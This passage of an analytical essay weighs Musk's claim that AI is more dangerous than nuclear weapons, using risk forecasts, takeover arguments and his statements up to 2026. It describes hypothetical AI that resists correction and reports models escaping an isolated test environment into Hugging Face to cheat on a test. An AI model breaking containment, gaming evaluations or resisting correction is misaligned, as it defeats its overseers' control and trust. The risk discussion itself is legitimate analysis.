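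Pinker also makes a practical argument, that engineers test a technology before they rely on it and keep adjusting it for safety. That reasonably describes how people build bridges, but Musk worried that companies racing each other to build AI would not take the time to do this.

### The argument behind the comparison

Musk never set out the nuclear comparison as a formal argument, but his remarks amount to this:

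1. People will probably build a superintelligence.
2. They may lose control of it.
3. The harm could then exceed that of a nuclear war.
4. Governments do not let just anyone build nuclear weapons.
5. So governments should oversee AI at least as closely.

The prediction that people will build a superintelligence looks much stronger now than it did in 2018. Pinker wrote that year that he knew of no projects to build a general AI and that the concept was "barely coherent", but Vicarious, DeepMind and OpenAI were already working towards one. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022 a panel of skilled forecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance, and a panel of experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). A gold medal is a long way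 from superintelligence, but it weakens any argument that relied on progress being slow.

Loss of control is harder to judge because it takes several steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays them out, starting, as Bostrom does, with a machine that has the wrong goal and resists correction. The machine wins because it has already improved its own design until it far exceeds human intelligence. This self-improvement is the most doubtful step. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that even if a machine designs a faster chip, manufacturing it still takes factories, energy and time.

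Skeptics sometimes object that the disaster requires several steps, and a failure at any one would prevent it. Each extra step does lower the probability, but four fairly plausible steps can still leave a substantial risk. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in a similar chain of events running to 2070, and Hadshar reproduces his figures. Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically, and an 80 percent chance that people then have strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40 percent chance that safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power, and a 65 percent chance that some of the power-seeking systems then do very great damage, for example more than $1 trillion. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so they can be multiplied. The result,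 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, is about 0.14, or a 14 percent chance of damage on that scale. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5 percent.

The step from nuclear weapons to AI oversight has a different weakness, which is that AI has many peaceful uses and warheads have none. Governments lose little by forbidding private companies to make warheads. Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI, and governments allow companies to run reactors but license and inspect them. This is roughly what Musk asked for in Austin, although his talk of warheads suggested something much stricter. He also didn't need so large a claim to justify a regulator, since governments already inspect aircraft and test drugs, which are nowhere near as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

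### What "more dangerous" could mean

If "dangerous" means the worst possible harm, Musk has a strong case, provided a superintelligence can be built. A machine that escaped human control might start a nuclear war, so the worst outcome from AI is at least as bad as the worst from nuclear weapons. It could also be worse. Forecasters who doubt that nuclear war would kill everyone point out that nobody is likely to bomb the Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands. A machine could go after the survivors, though it might have little reason to.

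"Dangerous" can also mean hard to control. Musk compared AI to nuclear technology in this sense in a 2015 conversation with Bill Gates and Robin Li, the head of Baidu. He said of nuclear research, "Releasing the energy is easy; containing that energy safely is very difficult" (CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence*, 2015). He wanted "vastly more effort" to go into AI safety than into advancing AI, and feared the equivalent of a nuclear meltdown, which is a reactor accident rather than an attack. Fission does not fit his claim well, because physicists ran a controlled reactor in Chicago in 1942, more than two years before anyone exploded an atomic bomb. Fusion fits it better, because engineers exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and are still trying to build a fusion power station. A superintelligence would be harder to control than either in one respect,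 because it could resist being dismantled, which a warhead cannot do.

The remaining meaning is how likely the harm is, and here there are numbers to compare. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They argued in teams and estimated the chances of various disasters. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

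| Outcome | Group | AI | Nuclear weapons | AI divided by nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe | Domain experts | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 |
| Extinction | Domain experts | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |

AI is the greater risk in three of the four rows. The exception is the superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe, where nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to be the cause. The experts' rows are less reliable than they look, because AI experts estimated the risk from AI and a separate group of only 13 nuclear experts estimated the risk from nuclear weapons. Each group may have taken its own subject more seriously.

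The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe less likely than a nuclear one, but much more likely to cause extinction if it happened. In 10,000 versions of this century that matched their median estimates, nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe in 400 and extinction in about 7, so roughly one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would kill almost everyone. AI would cause a catastrophe in only 213 but extinction in 38, so more than one AI catastrophe in six would do the same. Because these ratios divide one median by another, they are only a rough guide to what any individual forecaster believed. Musk was talking about a "species-level risk", so extinction is the fairer test of his claim, and both groups thought AI much more likely than nuclear weapons to cause it. Even so, the superforecasters gave AI less than one chance in 250 of wiping out humanity by 2100.

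In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10 percent from AI and 0.1 percent from nuclear war, a ratio of 100 to 1. The superforecasters' ratio is about 5 to 1, which contradicts Hadshar's claim that they and Ord agree on the ratios between risks. Ord also counted outcomes that destroy humanity's long-term potential but leave people alive, so his figures should be somewhat higher than estimates of extinction alone.

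Musk was describing what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, but the forecasts in the table also cover futures in which nobody does. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that general AI would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. Much of the superforecasters' lack of concern about AI therefore came from doubt that it would arrive soon enough to cause extinction by 2100.

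None of these numbers deserves much trust. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In a parallel survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages made the estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower, according to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The question's format probably affects professional forecasters less, but nobody knows by how much. Four months of debate barely changed either group's estimates (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). On the first 38 questions with known answers, the institute found that the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction than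 the rest.

The tournament also closed a month before ChatGPT came out, so it predates the AI boom that followed. More recent figures tend to come from individuals. At a 2026 event with two Chinese AI experts, transcribed by Pekingnology, a speaker cited an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity. That is far above the tournament's medians, but it doesn't show which danger is greater without a matching figure for nuclear war.

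### Objections to the comparison

Nuclear weapons have killed people in two cities, while superintelligence in 2018 was only an idea. That June, the New York Times described Musk and Zuckerberg as disagreeing over the risks of "something that doesn't exist yet". The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safeguards for general AI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects such objections along with replies to them. One reply to Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars is that companies are already spending heavily to build more capable AI, so a better analogy would be moving humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

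That reply shows that preparing is sensible, but it doesn't show that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A nuclear war on the scale that Musk's comparison needs is hypothetical too. Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not come close to killing a tenth of humanity, and most of the tournament's forecasters took the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero. They had to estimate the risk from near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, and from disputed models of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. The evidence for nuclear catastrophe is still much better, because the weapons and the plans for using them already exist.

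Deterrence is another difference. A government that launches nuclear missiles can expect to lose its own cities, and Musk relied on this when he tweeted that a first strike would be suicide for North Korea. It is hard to see what anyone could threaten a runaway superintelligence with, since it would have no cities and might have copies of itself elsewhere. This is a flaw in the analogy, but it makes AI look more dangerous. Rival governments might still deter each other from racing to build one, but they would need to know what the others were building, and a data center training a dangerous model looks much like any other.

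The most serious objection to Musk's policy is that inspectors can control nuclear weapons by tracking uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to process, while AI is software that anyone can copy. People who think control is possible answer that training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which only a few factories can make. Naam raised chip factories to argue that a machine could not improve itself overnight, but the same bottleneck gives governments something to count and inspect. Tracking chips works only before and during training, though, because a finished model is a file that a thief can copy without training it again.

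### The self-driving forecast

In Austin, Musk made one prediction that could be checked within two years. He said that by the end of 2019 self-driving would cover "essentially all modes of driving" and be at least 100 to 200 percent safer than a person, which presumably means two or three times as safe. But at the end of 2019 every Tesla on sale still needed a human driver to watch the road, and the company did not begin testing its city-street software with customers until October 2020. He had also been wrong in 2015, when he told an audience at Tsinghua University in Beijing that fully automated cars were "technologically" no problem within three years (Tsinghua SEM). Earlier in the Austin session he admitted that people had called him "a little optimistic about timelines".

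The failed forecast weakens one part of Musk's argument, his claim about how fast AI was improving. He had cited self-driving as proof, alongside AlphaGo, but it showed how long a system that works most of the time can take to become one that people can trust without supervision. His dates for superintelligence are probably too early as well.

But a late superintelligence could be just as dangerous as an early one, though people would have longer to prepare. Self-driving is also narrow AI, which Musk had said was not the threat. The forecasters of 2022, who were much less worried about extinction than Musk, also misjudged the pace of AI, but they expected too little progress rather than too much.

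## Since 2018: how the warnings were reused, and what Musk now says and does

In September 2018, six months after the Austin session, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, and that it had been futile. He said he worried less than before, mostly because he had become more fatalistic. He campaigned for restraint again in 2023 and 2024, but by then he was also building AI. In the summer of 2026 he advised people to "enjoy the ride".

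### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Musk signed it, but no major laboratory paused. He had asked for much the same thing in front of the governors in 2017, but the letter specified, if crudely, which systems the pause would cover. It would not affect self-driving cars or most medical software, which Zuckerberg had been defending.

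Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, before he asked others to stop. When he announced it in July 2023, he said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. The company makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX.

The other famous warning of that year came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Musk's name is not among the prominent signatories, although the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, became an adviser to xAI that summer.

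The statement is weaker than Musk's claim in Austin that AI was "far more dangerous" than nuclear weapons. Its signatories asked governments to give AI the same kind of attention as nuclear war, and someone who thinks nuclear war is a much more likely disaster could sign it without contradicting themselves. A Washington Post headline reported a risk of extinction "on par with nukes", which turned a claim about priorities into one about the size of the danger.

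### "10 to 20 percent"

In March 2024, Musk told a conference that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent. He said a good outcome was still more likely.

Politicians now quote the estimate as Musk's own. In September 2026 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, said Musk had told him that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Cruz cited Musk as an authority, much as Bostrom's institute had when it used Musk's 2014 tweet to promote Bostrom's book. But Musk had explicitly taken the figure from Hinton, so it is not a second, independent estimate.

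### The trial against OpenAI

Musk repeated his warning under oath in the spring of 2026, in a federal court in Oakland, California. He was suing OpenAI and Sam Altman for $150 billion, claiming they had abandoned the non-profit mission the three had agreed on in 2015. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, tried to keep AI's threat to humanity out of the trial. Before the jurors came in, she told the lawyers, particularly Musk's, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

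Musk got around her when a lawyer asked him to define artificial general intelligence. He said it meant AI "as smart as any human", and added that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. He said he had long had "extreme concerns", and raised the prospect that superhuman AI might kill everyone. The fact that he said this under oath adds little weight, because nobody doubted that he had held these views since 2014. He also had an interest in stating them strongly, since the more dangerous the technology was, the worse OpenAI's alleged betrayal would look.

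His lawyers also called Stuart Russell, the textbook author who had signed the 2015 letter on AI safety, as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour. Russell testified that the first company to develop general AI would gain a large and growing lead, and that the "winner take all" struggle for that lead was a threat to humanity. His warning also applied to Musk's own company, xAI, which is competing for that lead. The judge had made a similar point with the jury out of the room, remarking that Musk, "despite these risks", was creating a company "in the exact same space".

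In May the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). They found that Musk had filed it too late, and the judge then dismissed the case. The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission or whether AI is dangerous.

### The interviews of 2026

Musk gave his fullest recent account of his position in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, recorded on 20 July 2026 and published three days later. He predicted that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years. When she asked whether humans would still be in control in ten years, he said it was unlikely. If AI surpassed humans by much more than humans surpass chimpanzees, he said, it was hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge. Bostrom had made the same argument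 twelve years earlier, using gorillas as the comparison.

SmokingJoe (2026), in *Elon Musk on AI*, copied the magazine's title for the video to a web forum: "humans will no longer be in control in ten years". Although the magazine had conducted the interview itself, its title dropped the word "unlikely", just as "potentially" had been dropped earlier.

The conclusion Musk drew had changed since 2018. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) quotes him telling Minton Beddoes that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI" and that "you can just sort of be sad about it or join the club". He advised looking on the bright side, by which he meant an age of abundance in which everyone can have almost anything they want.

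Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board a rocket that had a 10 to 20 percent chance of exploding and killing him. He said yes, and that all anyone could do was reduce the odds of a bad outcome (赵, in *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese report of the interview). This is a very high risk even for a rocket. NASA required SpaceX's own crew capsule to have less than a 1 in 270 chance of killing its crew. A company that builds a superintelligence also accepts the risk for everybody, including people who would rather not take it, whereas an astronaut accepts it only for themselves.

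According to АПН's *Илон Маск рассказал "Экономисту", что наступит век всеобщего изобилия* (2026), a Russian account, Musk said that even if there were a stop button, it would probably be better not to press it, because the most likely result of AI was abundance for all. If the translation is right, he had changed his position since July 2023, when he would have paused AI but thought it impossible. In 2026 he also said that the gamble was worth taking.

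He kept up the same tone in the autumn. Asked at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September about the fear that AI would wipe out humanity, Musk answered that he did not want to disappoint anyone, but everyone was going to die one day anyway (Topçu, 2026, *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zeka" açıklaması*). It was a joke, and he spent other parts of the session on how to make AI safer. As an argument it would fail, because people dying one by one is very different from everyone dying at once and leaving no later generations.

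In early October he returned to his 2014 tweet about humanity as a "biological boot loader" for superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he now thought humanity might count as a success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth, though he was still concerned about safety. This is probably the largest change in his thinking, because in 2014 he had feared that humanity would play this role.

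Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson interviewed him for a podcast released on 20 October. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) previewed the conversation, which was partly about Musk's months in the Trump administration. Musk said that only AI and robots could solve the national debt, and that he should have gone back to AI "a little sooner". He also said, according to a Chinese translation of excerpts (虎嗅网, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能*, 2026), that the threat to human survival remains and that he has never denied it.

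He told Isaacson that AI would be safe if it sought the truth and was curious about everything, and that it should never be trained to believe two contradictory things. His example was HAL 9000, which was ordered to deliver the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and killed them to satisfy both orders. At MIT in 2014 he had called HAL "a puppy dog" compared with the AI he feared. The example does show how conflicting orders can go wrong, but it is less clear why a curious machine would be safe, since people have dissected many animals they were curious about. 虎嗅网's list of the interview's main points includes the idea that an AI trained on endless stories of machines destroying humanity might absorb their hostility, in which case Musk's own talk of "summoning the demon" would add to the problem.

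A week after the Economist interview appeared, *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented that line as a "quote of the day" on the technology site TechRadar, almost twelve years after Musk said it. The wording is nearly exact, with "we are" for "we're".

### Rivals as inspectors

In 2017 and 2018 Musk had wanted a public agency, but now he wanted the leading companies to review each other's models for a week or two before release. The government would step in only if a company raised a problem and its rival did nothing about it. He told The Economist that an official without deep technical knowledge would find it "quite difficult" to judge whether a model was fit for release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). At the All-In Summit he said the participants would be xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic,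 Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese companies. They would check, for example, whether a model helps people build biological or nuclear weapons, or deliberately deceives them. "Instead of grading your own homework," he said, "you would at least have competitors grading your homework" (International Business Times, *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown*, 2026).

The plan's advantages are that the companies have the expertise and could start at once, and that it would include Chinese laboratories, which no American regulator could arrange. But it relies on competing companies to cooperate voluntarily, and Musk had told the governors that companies in a race could not risk holding back. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2026, but their agreement to test each other's models got as far as contracts and then collapsed, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic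 Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. xAI also did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which six of its competitors share information about threats.

A review by competitors before release would also come too late for some accidents, because they happen during internal testing. On 21 July, the day after Musk recorded the Economist interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal test.

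In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a plan for slowing AI down, with outside evaluators inside the companies and a role for governments. Musk reposted it with the words "Dario is right". Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, read this as support for a slowdown. But 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reported that Musk had since explained that he agreed with Amodei about the danger but did not accept the whole plan. The second reading fits much better with what Musk had told The Economist in July. Zuckerberg's position had hardly changed since 2017, and he said that each company should make its own models safe at its own pace.

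### Is Musk a hypocrite?

When Steven Pinker called Musk a hypocrite in 2018, Musk could reply that his cars ran on narrow AI. He can no longer say that, because his company xAI is trying to build the kind of AI he warned about.

This affects how much weight to give Musk's word, though not whether the warning is true. He had always asked people to give his word a good deal of weight, by telling them he had seen the most advanced AI and they had not.

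The best evidence that Musk meant his warnings is from August 2024. California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, a bill that would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk said that it was "a tough call" but that the state should probably pass the bill, although it would have applied to xAI. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 xAI also agreed to the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, while Meta refused to sign any part of the code.

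At the All-In Summit, Musk mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for saying there was a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity and then asking investors how many shares they would like (澎湃新闻). By then he had a similar financial interest, since he had taken SpaceX public with xAI as part of it (Advanced Television, *Musk*, 2026), and his own estimate of the risk was up to twice as high.

Musk defends taking part in the AI race by arguing that nobody can stop it alone, so one can either watch or join, and those who join have some chance of steering it. He is surely right that he could not stop it alone, but he has tried to steer it before. He testified that he helped found OpenAI as a "counterpoint" to Google, and he later sued OpenAI for becoming what he had wanted to prevent. A new competitor also pushes the others to move faster. In 2024 xAI built a data center with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in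 about four months, and was proud of the speed.

Taking part in the AI race would still be defensible if xAI were safer than its rivals, but it does not seem to be. The Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded, graded the leading companies on safety twice in 2025, giving xAI a D both times and the best companies a C+. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and a day later xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that its main competitors usually publish. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission. In January 2026 regulators in Britain, the European Union and California were investigating Grok because people were using it to digitally undress women and, in some cases, children in photographs. These failures are not existential risks, but they give little reason to think that Musk's presence in the race makes it safer.

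The word "hypocrite" probably fits Musk better in 2023, when he asked others to pause two weeks after registering a company of his own, than in 2026. He now builds AI and would not press the stop button, which is at least consistent. The objection to his current position is that he considers a 10 to 20 percent chance of killing everyone acceptable, when nobody else has agreed to take that risk.

### The old claims in December 2026

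In Austin, Musk asked why AI had no oversight, and governments have since introduced some. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, and the Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government see unreleased models (Quiroz-Gutierrez). Most of these measures provide what Musk called "insight" in 2017. None of the three state laws requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model, so they are still far less strict than the rules for nuclear reactors or warheads.

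Later events have supported Musk's stories about machines with badly chosen goals. The OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to get a good score, much as the program in his spam story got rid of humans to get rid of spam. In the following weeks, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models. The first of these disclosures came about twenty months after the ten-year limit in Musk's deleted 2014 comment. But the models were not superintelligent, people regained control, and nobody died. The incidents show that the first steps of the argument can happen, which many people doubted in 2018, but the last step is as uncertain as it was then.

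Leading AI researchers now give warnings as grave as Musk's. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. At the same event, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Both know far more about AI than Musk does, and neither shares his financial interest in taking a rocket company public.

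Musk's forecast that competition over AI would be the most likely cause of a third world war has held up worst so far, although he gave no date. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. Both armies now use drones that can steer themselves to a target, which is closer to what Putin told the schoolchildren than to Musk's tweet about it. The rivalry over AI is real, though. Before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, experts thought a sweeping agreement on AI unlikely, according to *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026). Musk told The Economist that the world was probably heading for abundance by 2036, but he named one thing that might prevent it, which was global thermonuclear war, according to 赵.
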